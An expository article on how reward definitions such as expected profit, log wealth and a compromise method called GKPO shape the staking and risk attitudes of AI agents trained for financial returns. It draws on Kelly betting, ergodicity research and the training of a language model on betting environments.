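# Risk attitudes of AI agents trained to maximize financial returns

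## How a reward turns into an attitude toward risk

An agent that bets or trades for money has to decide what to bet on and how much to stake. Good forecasts help it choose bets, while the size of the stake depends on its attitude to risk. Economists define this attitude by comparing how much the agent values a gamble with the gamble's average payoff. A risk-neutral agent values the gamble at that average, a risk-averse agent values it lower, and a risk-seeking agent values it higher. Over a long run of bets, this attitude can determine whether an account grows or empties.

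Developers now train AI agents to earn financial returns, and they give real or simulated money to language models whose training had little to do with finance. Anyone who trains an agent to earn returns must choose a reward definition, the rule that turns a financial result into the number the agent is trained to increase. That number could be profit in dollars, the logarithm of the bankroll, return minus a penalty for volatility, or rank on a leaderboard. The best stake depends on which reward is chosen, even when the bets and the odds are the same.

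### From wealth to reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats a language model as a policy that maps a prompt to probabilities over complete responses. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout, and the reward definition gives each rollout a number. The training algorithm then computes an advantage, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a measure of how good an action was relative to average. The algorithm makes a rollout's actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

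Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm popular for training language models, compares each rollout with a group of rollouts on the same prompt. *CoRPO* (2025) gives the advantage as the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward. Suppose four rollouts start with $100 and end with $0, $90, $110 and $400. If the reward is the final bankroll in dollars, the mean is $150 and the advantages are −150, −60, −40 and +250. Training strongly reinforces whatever the $400 rollout did, even if it won by luck, and penalizes going broke only two and a half times as heavily as losing $10. If the reward is log wealth instead, the reward for going broke is minus infinity. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a language model trained on a wealth-based reward, notes that a ruined rollout's advantage is then also minus infinity.

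Since the algorithm raises the average reward over many rollouts, what matters is the shape of the curve that leads from final wealth to reward. It plays the part of the utility function in economics. EconPort's *Measuring Risk-Aversion*, a university handbook page, gives the standard rule: a straight line makes an agent risk neutral, a curve that flattens as wealth rises makes it risk averse, and a curve that steepens makes it risk seeking. (A prize for finishing first can steepen the curve in this way.)

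Suppose an agent with $100 bets $20 at even money that a coin will land heads, and the coin does so 60% of the time. The agent ends with either $120 or $80, and the average is $104. The certainty equivalent of this gamble is the sure amount the agent would find exactly as good. It is $104 if the reward is linear in dollars, about $102.03 if the reward is the logarithm of wealth, and about $105.83 if the reward is the square of wealth.

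Relative risk aversion measures how much the reward function curves. If u(w) is the reward at wealth w, it equals −w × u″(w) / u′(w), which is 0 for expected profit and 1 for log wealth. An agent with constant relative risk aversion stakes the same share of its bankroll on a given bet whether it has a hundred dollars or a million.

### One coin, very different stakes

Each dollar staked on the coin earns 20 cents on average, so an agent that maximizes expected profit stakes its whole bankroll on every flip. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed that this strategy makes the average bankroll grow as fast as possible, but that a gambler who keeps following it goes broke with probability one. Starting from $25, ten all-in flips give a 0.6% chance of $25,600 and a 99.4% chance of nothing, for an average of about $155. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*,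 point out that maximizing expected wealth means staking everything however small the advantage is.

If the reward is instead log wealth and the agent stakes a share f of its bankroll, the expected change in reward per flip is 0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f). As f rises, wins add to this at a rate of 0.6/(1 + f) and losses subtract from it at a rate of 0.4/(1 − f). The two rates are equal at f = 0.2. This is the Kelly stake, 20% of the current bankroll, and it makes the bankroll grow by about 2% per flip.

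That 2% is compound growth. The average gain is 4% per flip, and over many flips the gap becomes enormous. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, calculated that 300 flips at the Kelly stake turn $25 into about $3.2 million on average, while the median result is $10,504. A few very lucky sequences carry the average. The median is lower because a win followed by a loss does not return the bettor to the start: 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. (A fair coin that adds 50% or removes 40% of the bankroll shows the same split in starker form, with a rising average and a shrinking typical result.)

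For other bets, let p be the true chance of winning and c the chance implied by the price, which is 50% at even money. The edge is p − c, and the Kelly stake is

(p − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if the edge is not positive. On the coin this is 0.10/0.50, or 20%. Lynn, in *The Kelly Criterion*, compares the coin with a loaded die that shows six 20% of the time and pays 5 to 1. The expected profit per dollar is again 20 cents, but the Kelly stake falls to 4%, because the bet loses four times out of five. An agent that looked only at expected profit would see no difference between them.

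The same calculation gives the best stake on the coin for other constant levels of relative risk aversion:

| Reward | Relative risk aversion | Best stake | Average gain per flip | Compound growth per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in dollars | 0 | 100% | 20% | Ruin |
| Square root of wealth | 0.5 | 38.5% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Log wealth | 1 | 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| −1 divided by wealth | 2 | 10.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

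The agent in the square-root row is risk averse by definition, yet it stakes almost twice the Kelly share and its bankroll barely grows. Beyond a stake of roughly 39%, compound growth on this coin turns negative, even though every bet is favourable. Calling an agent risk averse is therefore not very informative without a number for how risk averse it is.

People don't find the right stake easily either. Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 and half an hour to bet on this coin. They told the players the odds and promised to pay their final balance up to a cap, which was $250. Betting a constant 10% to 20% of the bankroll on each flip would have reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, 28% went bust, and 18 of the 61 bet their entire bankroll on a single flip.

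### Ruin, and the case for staking less

*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016) defines ruin as wealth reaching zero, but in practice a bettor who has lost too much to recover is also ruined. The Kelly stake never commits the whole bankroll to a bet that can lose, so it avoids zero, at least when money is finely divisible. It can still lead to severe losses. Hsieh and Barmish consider a coin that wins 99% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 98% of the bankroll. Over 252 flips, the bettor has a 92% chance of losing at least once, and each loss takes 98% of the bankroll.

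The usual remedy is fractional Kelly, which means betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake. On the 60% coin, half Kelly is a bet of 10% of wealth and keeps about three quarters of the growth. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) reports a simulation of 700 successive favourable bets, each returning $1.14 per dollar on average. Across 1,000 runs starting from $1,000, full Kelly had a median result of $17,269 and a worst result of $18, while half Kelly had a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145.

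People have long disagreed about whether log wealth deserves special status. Kelly's case for it rested on long-run growth, not on how gamblers feel about money. Logarithms of growth add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and the Kelly bettor will with probability one eventually pull ahead of anyone who stakes a different constant share. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that maximizing log wealth is best only for someone whose utility is logarithmic, and that no run of bets is long enough to guarantee a good result. Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, concedes both points. Samuelson's objection also applies to training, because a developer who rewards log wealth has chosen a particular degree of risk aversion, which Haghani and Dewey consider lower than most people's.

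Staking less than full Kelly also makes sense regardless of taste for risk, because the formula needs the true probability and a real bettor has only an estimate. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time but an agent believes the figure is 70%, it will stake 40%, and its bankroll will slowly shrink. At half Kelly, the same agent stakes 20%, which is the correct full Kelly stake. An agent that errs by ten points in the other direction sees no edge and doesn't bet. Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, tested staking rules on horse racing, basketball and soccer with imperfect forecasts, and found an adaptive form of fractional Kelly a very suitable choice across a wide range of settings.

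### When expected profit is harmless

Expected profit can still be a good reward when bet sizes are fixed and winnings aren't reinvested. Suppose Lynn starts with $100 and bets $1 on each of 300 flips of the coin. The expected gain is $60, and going bust would take 100 more tails than heads. The standard deviation of the total is only about $17, so the average fairly describes what will happen. Kelly made the same point with a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. That gambler should maximize expected profit on every bet.

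Results add when stakes are flat and multiply when winnings are reinvested. With flat stakes, a loss doesn't change the size of the next bet, and good and bad flips average out in the total. With reinvested stakes, each result multiplies the bankroll, so a single total loss erases all earlier gains and leaves nothing to bet. An agent trained on profit from small, fixed-size trades could therefore look sensible, then bet ruinously once it can choose its own stakes and reinvest its winnings. Flat stakes are also safe only if they are small relative to the bankroll. An agent that starts with $100 and bets $50 each time can lose everything in two flips.

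### Three places an attitude can come from

How much an agent risks may reflect its training reward, the learning process or, if it is a language model, its prompt and any tendencies it had before financial training.

*KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent bets through a season of matches, defines the reward after each matchday as the change in log wealth. Over the season these changes sum to the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth, so the ideal agent for this reward is a Kelly bettor, though training may not produce that agent.

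The learning process can make an agent risk-averse even when the reward is neutral toward risk. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied epsilon-greedy, a simple algorithm that usually picks the action with the best average record and occasionally picks at random. When one lever always pays 0 and another pays +1 or −1 with equal chance, a risk-neutral agent would have no preference, but under the conditions of their theorem the algorithm chooses the safe lever with probability approaching one. After a few bad draws, the risky lever's average falls below zero and the algorithm mostly stops pulling it, so it gets few new results to correct the average. After good draws, it keeps pulling the lever, and new results soon bring the inflated average down. For a while the bias persists even when the risky lever pays more on average. Haupt and Narayanan restored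 risk neutrality either by reweighting results according to how likely each choice had been or by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions.

Language-model training can introduce its own bias toward risk-taking. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that this division makes models overconfident when they predict chance outcomes, and that removing it, with the reward unchanged, gave calibrated predictions. The experiments tested forecasts rather than stakes, but a model that estimates a 60% chance at 70% will overbet under any reward that ties the stake to the forecast. Even when developers set a risk attitude deliberately, the agent may not match it. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained five agents with different risk settings built into the learning rule, and the one set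 to be risk neutral was slightly risk averse.

Reward training starts from a language model that has already learned from other data. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* notes that modern methods commonly penalize drifting from that starting model. The model may therefore keep earlier habits of caution or boldness even if the financial reward does not encourage them.

An instruction in the prompt to "maximize profit" is text that the model reads, not a training reward. No algorithm scores the result and adjusts the model to raise the score, so how much the model stakes depends on how it interprets the words and on the habits it already has. The instruction is also ambiguous. Taken literally, maximizing expected profit means betting everything on the 60% coin on every flip, but few people who gave the instruction would want a 99.4% chance of being broke after ten flips. A model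 that stakes 20% may have understood the request better than one that stakes everything. Much of the evidence on language models that bet, trade and gamble comes from instructions like this one, so we cannot tell from it what training on a financial reward would have done to the same models.

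## A learning agent in a repeated coin toss, paid in money or in growth

Training an agent from scratch in a game simple enough to solve by hand can show how a financial reward affects it. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, used a repeated coin toss. Their agent starts with a bankroll of 100 and decides before each flip what share of it to stake, from nothing to everything. The coin is fair. Heads adds 50% of the amount staked, and tails removes 40%. They trained the agent with two rewards: the change in the bankroll after each flip, and the change in the bankroll's logarithm.

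### The two best stakes

If the agent stakes a share F, heads multiplies the bankroll by 1 + 0.5F and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4F. The average of the two is 1 + 0.05F, so the expected bankroll after T flips is

100 × (1 + 0.05F)^T.

This rises with F however many flips there are. An agent that maximizes expected money therefore stakes everything on every flip.

With log wealth as the reward, the average change per flip is

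½ log(1 + 0.5F) + ½ log(1 − 0.4F) = ½ log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

The expression inside the last logarithm peaks where 0.1 − 0.4F = 0, at F = 0.25. This is the Kelly stake for the coin, and it typically grows the bankroll by 0.62% per flip. At a stake of 50%, typical growth is zero because a win and a loss cancel exactly (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Above 50%, the typical bankroll shrinks.

A player who stakes everything on each flip multiplies the bankroll by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails, so one of each leaves 90% of the money. To break even over 1,000 flips, the player needs h heads, where 1.5^h × 0.6^(1000 − h) is at least 1. Taking logarithms gives 0.4055h ≥ 0.5108 × (1000 − h), so h must be at least 558. The chance of that with a fair coin is about 1 in 7,000.

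| Flips at full stake | Expected bankroll | Median bankroll | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 1.5 × 10²³ | about 10⁻²¹ | 0.014% |

The expected value in the last row comes almost entirely from series with around 714 heads. The chance of that many heads is below 1 in 10⁴⁰, so in practice nobody will receive that money.

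Baumann and colleagues describe the problem in terms of ergodicity. A reward is ergodic if its average over many players at one moment equals its average over one player's time in the game. With a flat stake of one unit, both averages are 0.05 units, so the gains are ergodic. They are not ergodic when the stake is the whole bankroll, because the average gain over all players grows with each flip while a single player's gain per flip tends to zero as the money disappears. For an agent that always stakes the same share, changes in log wealth are ergodic because they don't depend on the size of the bankroll. Raising their expected value therefore also raises a single account's long-run growth.

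### What the agents learned

Baumann and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with the default settings of a standard implementation. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran each learned policy 100 times for 1,000 flips each. The agent trained on money ended with a median bankroll of 0.00025 and a mean of 115. The agent trained on log wealth ended with a median of 5,645 and a mean of 15,883.

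Very few runs account for the mean of 115. The hundred runs totaled about 11,500, and the poorer half contributed at most about a hundredth of one unit to that total. More surprisingly, the agent trained on log wealth also had the higher mean, even though the other agent's training was meant to raise expected money. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to the small number of test runs. When they ran the money-trained policy a million times, its mean was about 48,010, because the larger sample included some very lucky runs.

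Someone who owned all million accounts would have about 48 billion, while someone who owned a single account would most likely have almost nothing. Even the owner of all the accounts could do much better by staking exactly 25% on every flip, which gives an expected bankroll of about 25 million per account after 1,000 flips. Most of that average comes from series with about 556 heads, give or take 16. A million runs would include a couple of hundred series with at least 556 heads, so the owner would collect most of the expected money. The money-trained policy therefore does poorly both for a single account and on the average that its training was meant to maximize.

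Neither agent learned the stake that was best for its reward. The money-trained agent's median matches a constant stake of about 69%, not the optimal 100%. The median of the agent trained on log wealth, 5,645, matches a stake of about 10%, not the optimal 25%, which would have given a median of about 49,800. A 40% stake would also give a median of 5,645, but with a far higher mean. These estimates assume that an agent always stakes the same share of its wealth, which can't be quite right for the money-trained agent, since a constant 69% stake would typically give a mean in the tens of billions over a million runs. That agent probably staked less once it had become rich.

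Part of the explanation is that PPO estimates expected values from the episodes it has played, and those estimates are noisy. For the agent trained on log wealth, raising the stake from 10% to 25% improves the average reward by only 0.22 percentage points per flip, while a single flip at 25% raises the bankroll by 12.5% or lowers it by 10%. An agent would need more than 10,000 flips at each stake to tell the two apart reliably. Baumann and colleagues also note that the numbers differ between training runs, although training on log wealth gave better results throughout.

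Some of the agents trained on log wealth got stuck staking nothing. Baumann and colleagues call this a local optimum, but the formula above shows that growth rises as soon as the stake leaves zero. The cause must therefore be the learning process. An agent that stakes nothing receives a reward of exactly zero on every flip, so it can't learn from those rewards what a small bet would have earned.

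### When the rules of the game are unknown

Baumann and colleagues could choose the logarithm because they knew how the game worked. For games whose workings are unknown, they propose using data to learn a function of wealth whose changes have the same spread at every level of wealth. They first record a series of rounds and fit a smooth curve that estimates the typical size of the next change at each level of wealth. They then build a function whose slope is one divided by that size, so it rises steeply where changes are small and gently where they are large.

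In the coin game, the size of the next change is proportional to the bankroll u, so the slope is proportional to 1/u and the function is a logarithm. With flat stakes, the changes would be the same size at every bankroll, so the slope would be constant and the reward would be money. The method can therefore produce either reward, depending on how gains accumulate.

To test it, Baumann and colleagues recorded one series at full stake, learned the function from that series and used the learned function to train a PPO agent. This agent had a median bankroll of 17,517 and a mean of 956,884. It did better than the agent trained on the exact logarithm, but the difference could be luck, given how much training runs vary.

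They also tried the exponential reward that is common in research on risk-averse reinforcement learning. With the risk-averse form of this reward, the agent consistently learned to stake nothing. The reward makes the best stake a fixed sum instead of a fixed share of the agent's money. With a risk coefficient of 0.1 per unit of money, for example, the best stake on this coin is about 2.5 units, whether the agent has 100 units or a million. An agent that can only choose a share would have to keep reducing it as it grew richer.

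The learned function also helped somewhat outside betting. In simulations of balancing a pole and reaching with a robot arm, Baumann and colleagues changed the length of the pole or arm after training. Agents trained with the transformation coped slightly better with the new pole and much better with the new arm, over five runs of each task. The function currently depends only on accumulated reward, so in a market it would miss conditions such as volatility that also affect the size of the next gain or loss.

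### Other cases and other remedies

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reviews how ergodicity can fail more generally. It can fail when a reward depends on rewards already collected, when the agent can enter a state from which it never recovers, or when the environment keeps changing, for instance because other agents are also learning. A trading agent can meet all three conditions because it reinvests its gains, can go broke, and faces competitors that adapt. Letting the agent observe its current wealth doesn't restore ergodicity, because wealth keeps drifting instead of settling into a stable range.

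The review gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, but a robot that always goes direct will eventually be destroyed. This problem is easier than the coin toss because the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips, so an ordinary agent that plans that far ahead would choose it. In the coin toss, a longer horizon makes staking everything look even better in expected value.

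The same difficulty affects average-reward reinforcement learning, even though it maximizes reward per step over an unlimited horizon. According to the 2026 review, this method still averages over possible outcomes before it averages over time. In the coin toss, it would again lead the agent to stake everything.

The review covers two remedies besides the learned transformation. *Beyond expected value*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that maximizes a weighted mix of expected reward and the growth rate of a single run, which it estimates from the geometric mean of recent results. With all the weight on growth, the method learned a winning strategy for the coin toss. So far it works only when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, and the developer has to set the weight.

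The other remedy keeps the money reward but changes the length of training episodes. Suppose an agent can keep its bankroll or take a gamble that multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. It should gamble whenever the chance of losing is below 56% to maximize expected money, but only when that chance is below 44% to maximize growth. According to the review, agents that face such a choice once per episode learn to switch at the point that maximizes expected money, while agents that face it many times within an episode, with the results multiplying, learn to switch near the point that maximizes growth.

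This happens because huge wins become so rare over long episodes that the average the agent sees resembles the typical result. If the agent bets everything on each flip, the expected value after 10 flips comes mostly from series with about seven or more heads, which make up 17% of all series. After 100 flips, it comes mostly from series with about 71 or more heads, which make up roughly one in 60,000. The same money reward can therefore make an agent bold in short episodes and cautious in long ones. This caution is fragile, because with enough episodes the agent would see the big wins and the average would favour gambling again.

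### What the learning process adds

Big wins that occur in training have a lasting effect. A few of the money-trained agent's 100,000 episodes ended with very large bankrolls, and the agent came to value the risky policies behind them highly. Baumann and colleagues think this is why it became so bold.

Early losses can instead teach an agent to avoid risk. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. People and organizations tend to repeat what has worked and drop what has not, so, like the epsilon-greedy algorithm that Haupt and Narayanan studied, they rarely correct a bad first impression. Denrell and March showed that this biases them against risky and unfamiliar options, even when nobody dislikes risk itself.

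The effect is strongest in a learner that always takes the option with the best record and never experiments. Given a sure zero and a fair gamble, such a learner permanently drops the gamble the first time its running total falls below zero, which is bound to happen eventually. Denrell proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a bias remains even if the learner tries a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. Most learners that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also underestimate an option's value.

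The direction of the bias depends on the gamble. An option that usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot tends to have a good early record, so the same kind of learner can come to prefer it to a sure payment with the same average.

To correct the bias, Haupt and Narayanan divided each result by the square root of the probability of the choice that led to it, which made their learner risk neutral. Dividing by the probability itself would remove the bias from the learner's estimates, but in their simulations it made the learner risk seeking. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning, or less reliable memory, also increases risk-taking. However, these changes make the learner stay longer with options that really are bad.

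Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, showed that even a nearly optimal learner can avoid risk. They simulated bees foraging among blue and yellow flowers, with a small neural network controlling each bee's flight. Each bee made 100 foraging trips, and the bees that gathered the most nectar were the most likely to pass on their learning rules to the next generation. Nectar counted in direct proportion to its amount, so the reward was risk neutral. Flowers of one colour always held 0.7 microlitres, while flowers of the other held 1 microlitre a fifth of the time and were otherwise empty. The two colours swapped roles at some point in each bee's life, so only bees that learned quickly did well.

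After 500 generations, five of the ten simulations had produced bees that learned from reward. In a new environment, these bees were risk averse. Niv and colleagues got the same result when they evolved bees in a world without risk, and they supported the finding with a mathematical proof and a small robot.

Real bumblebees behave similarly. In an earlier experiment that Niv and colleagues describe, one flower type always held 2 microlitres of sugar solution, and the other held 6 microlitres a third of the time and nothing otherwise. The average was the same, but about 85% of visits went to the reliable flowers. A bee that remembered only its latest visit to each type would prefer the reliable flower two thirds of the time, because the last risky flower it tried was usually empty. Relying on recent experience makes sense in a changing world, and it produces a preference for steady rewards.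 Long-run growth can't explain the simulated bees' caution, because nectar adds up from trip to trip rather than multiplying.

This caution would help an agent trained on money by lowering its stake from 100%. But nothing would make the stake settle at 25%, and an agent trained on log wealth could stake too little. The 10% stake above fits that pattern, but the experiment can't separate the hot stove effect from ordinary training noise.

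In markets, it is even harder to tell bias from good judgment. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained trading agents in a simulated market to study how experiencing price bubbles changes their strategies, and whether those changes help prevent later bubbles. A trader that becomes cautious after a crash may have learned something true about bubbles, but its caution also affects the prices that it and other traders learn from next.

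### Samuelson's objection and the reply from growth

Although training on log wealth rescued the typical run, Samuelson argued that log wealth is the right reward only for people whose utility is logarithmic. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, he showed that a longer run of bets doesn't change this. For anyone whose utility is a power of wealth, such as its square root, the log bettor's strategy never becomes even a good approximation to the best one.

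In Baumann's coin toss, an agent whose reward is the square root of wealth should stake 50% of its wealth on every flip. At that stake its typical bankroll doesn't grow, but its expected reward rises by about 0.6% per flip because rare large gains raise the average. In Samuelson's view this agent has made no mistake. It puts more weight on large gains than a log bettor does, and playing longer gives it no reason to change its stake. Samuelson later made the point again in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, where he granted that the log bettor will very probably win but defended acting on one's "own tastes for risk".

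The physicist Ole Peters, who worked on the coin-toss experiment with Baumann, takes a different view in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*. The paradox concerns a game whose expected payoff is infinite but for which few people would pay much. Daniel Bernoulli explained this in the eighteenth century by proposing that people value the logarithm of money. Peters argued that Bernoulli had unknowingly calculated the growth rate of a single player's wealth over time. In his account, the logarithm comes from the way gains multiply, so no assumption about taste is needed. Peters also objected that if people may choose any utility function, they can use one to justify reckless bets.

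Some evidence suggests that people's attitudes to risk depend on the game. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which participants behaved roughly as if they valued log wealth when gains multiplied and money itself when gains added up. A fixed taste for risk would not predict that switch. But the experiment is about how people behave, while Samuelson's objection is about what someone with a given preference ought to do.

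An agent that cares about the long run doesn't have to maximize log wealth either. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes maximizing average log growth divided by its standard deviation. On a coin that wins 60% of the time at even money, the best stake under this rule is zero, because the ratio keeps rising as the stake shrinks. The Kelly stake on the same coin is 20% of wealth.

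The long run can also be very long, as *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* showed for risky investments. On Baumann's coin, a bettor who stakes 25% has only about an 85% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10% after 1,000 flips, and needs about 2,400 flips to raise that chance to 95%. Harry Markowitz, a founder of modern portfolio theory whom Ziemba quotes on this question, thought it fair to say that the log bettor does better in the long run, but added that this doesn't settle what an investor with a finite life and bills to pay should do.

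The stake an agent learns to place depends partly on whether its reward measures its own account or a pooled fund. A firm could run a thousand agents on independent coins and pool their money after every flip. Wins and losses would largely cancel within each round, and the fund would grow by nearly 5% per flip even if every agent staked its whole share. A reward based on the logarithm of the fund would favour those full stakes, while one based on the logarithm of each agent's separate account would favour stakes of 25%. The advantage of pooling depends on the bets being independent, which is rarely true of agents that trade in the same market.

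## A model trained with a reward between profit and log wealth

General Reasoning, the company behind KellyBench, has trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a language model with 120 billion parameters, on a reward between the two that Baumann and colleagues compared. *Avalon-M1* describes 200 steps of reinforcement learning across 147 simulated environments, including software projects, science problems, trading and six kinds of betting. General Reasoning used a standard group-based algorithm for most environments and its own method, Generalised Kelly Policy Optimisation (GKPO), for those where the goal was to build wealth over a long period.

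### A floor under the penalty for ruin

Log wealth is hard to train on because a bankrupt rollout would have an advantage of minus infinity, which would require an infinite update to the model. Rollouts that nearly go bankrupt are also a problem because, according to *Avalon-M1*, some of their penalties would be at least ten times the largest that GRPO can produce in a group of 16. A few such rollouts could therefore outweigh everything else in a batch.

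GKPO puts a floor under the penalty. Let X be a rollout's final bankroll as a multiple of its starting money, and let M be the average of X^β over the group. The advantage is

(1/β) × (X^β / M − 1).

A bankrupt rollout has X = 0, so its advantage is −1/β, the lowest possible. As β approaches 0, the advantage becomes the rollout's log wealth minus the group's average log wealth, which is the Kelly reward. At β = 1, the advantage is the rollout's final wealth minus the group's average wealth, divided by that average, which makes the agent risk neutral.

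General Reasoning set β to 0.2582 to put the floor at −3.87, the lowest advantage GRPO can produce in a group of 16. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so its minimum is minus the square root of 15, which occurs when fifteen rollouts tie and the last does worse. General Reasoning then multiplied the GKPO advantages by a factor of 2 to 6 so that their typical size matched GRPO's, which moved the actual floor to between −8 and −23. This factor changes how much each group changes the model but not which stakes the reward favours. The degree of risk aversion therefore resulted largely from a decision about the size of training signals.

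### Four rollouts under four rewards

Suppose four rollouts end with 2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.05 times their starting money. Their advantages depend on the reward as follows, with GKPO shown before the extra factor:

| Final bankroll | Log wealth | GKPO | Expected profit | Profit with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.13 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
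| 0.05 | −2.41 | −1.91 | −0.95 | −1.37 |

Log wealth and GKPO both reinforce the actions of the rollout that lost 20%, while expected profit discourages them. The near-bankrupt rollout lowers the group's average log wealth so much that any rollout ending with more than 56% of its starting money counts as better than average. The threshold is 70% under GKPO and 101% under expected profit.

Log wealth teaches a model that a 20% loss is much better than a 95% loss, but it doesn't teach the model to lose money. The threshold rises as near-bankruptcies become rarer. Expected profit treats the two losses as more alike, penalizing the 95% loss about four and a half times as much as the 20% loss, and it still gives the biggest reinforcement to whatever doubled the money.

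### How bold the compromise is

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, worked out which objective an advantage of this form increases. In GKPO's case it is the logarithm of the average of X^β, divided by β. An agent that maximizes this on a given task behaves as if its reward for final wealth X were X^β/β. The slope of that function is X^(β−1) and its second derivative is (β − 1) × X^(β−2), so the relative risk aversion is

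−X × (β − 1) × X^(β−2) / X^(β−1) = 1 − β,

or about 0.74. The agent is risk averse, but less so than a Kelly bettor.

For bets with a small edge, the best stake is inversely proportional to relative risk aversion, which makes it about 1.35 times the Kelly stake under GKPO. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the exact calculation gives 26.7% of the bankroll instead of 20%. Growth falls only from about 2.0% to 1.8% per flip, but large losses along the way become much more likely. With many small bets, a Kelly bettor has roughly a 50% chance of falling to half the starting bankroll at some point, while a bettor at 1.35 times Kelly has about a 72% chance. The chance of falling to a tenth rises from 10% to about 33%.

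*Avalon-M1* introduces GKPO as a method for environments where agents should be more risk averse. GKPO makes agents more risk averse than maximizing expected profit would, but less risk averse than maximizing expected log wealth would, whereas bettors with uncertain forecasts are usually advised to stake less than Kelly. According to *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019), this kind of objective approximately equals the average plus β/2 times the variance when β is small. Since GKPO applies it to log wealth, the agent will accept slightly lower average growth in exchange for more variable growth.

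A developer who wanted something like half Kelly could use the same formula with β = −1, which gives a relative risk aversion of 2. If one rollout in a group of 16 went bankrupt, its penalty would still be finite, at −15. But the other fifteen would all receive +1, whether they had doubled their money or lost most of it, so the model would learn nothing from the differences among them.

The figure of 0.74 also assumes that each rollout's outcomes are independent, as in a simulator that flips a new coin for each one. When an environment replays a past sports season, every rollout in a group bets on matches with the same results. Suppose each task is one flip of the 60% coin and the whole group sees the same side. Rollouts that staked more then do better than the rest of the group on heads and worse on tails. GKPO divides by the group's average either way, so it effectively adds up logarithms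 across tasks. The best policy is then to stake exactly 20%, for any β between 0 and 1. Training on plain profit without the division would still lead to staking everything. How much risk an agent trained with GKPO takes may therefore depend on whether its training data are simulated or historical.

Historical data create another problem, because a language model may have memorized the results. In a cricket-betting environment, General Reasoning found that bets won 61.8% of the time when a well-calibrated market implied 57.5%, which is consistent with the model using information from its earlier training. A model that learns how much to stake while it has such an edge will stake too much on future matches, where it doesn't have that edge.

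### Dividing by the group's spread

The last column of the table uses GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Within a single group, GRPO, GKPO and log wealth all rank the four rollouts by final bankroll. Their rankings differ when rollouts come from different groups, and a training batch contains many groups. Across Avalon's training rollouts, the rank correlation with log wealth's advantages was 0.82 for GRPO and 0.96 for GKPO, where 1 would mean an identical order.

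Suppose a second group of four rollouts, less volatile than the one above, ends with 1.02, 1.01, 0.99 and 0.98 times the starting money. GRPO gives −1.26 to the rollout that lost 2% in this group and −1.37 to the one that lost 95% in the group above. GKPO gives them −0.02 and −1.91. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which puts both groups on the same scale, so a 2% loss in the less volatile group counts almost as much as a 95% loss in the other.

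*Plan-R1* (2025) describes the same problem in a system that plans vehicle routes. Groups that contained unsafe trajectories had more variable rewards than safe groups, so GRPO gave less weight to the cases that mattered for safety. The researchers replaced the group's standard deviation with a fixed constant. A betting agent can learn the most about stakes from groups in which some rollouts go bankrupt and others get rich, but GRPO gives those groups less weight too.

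In very small groups, the division removes nearly all information about the size of reward differences. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, only the sign of the difference between their rewards remains, so it doesn't matter how much more one earns than the other.

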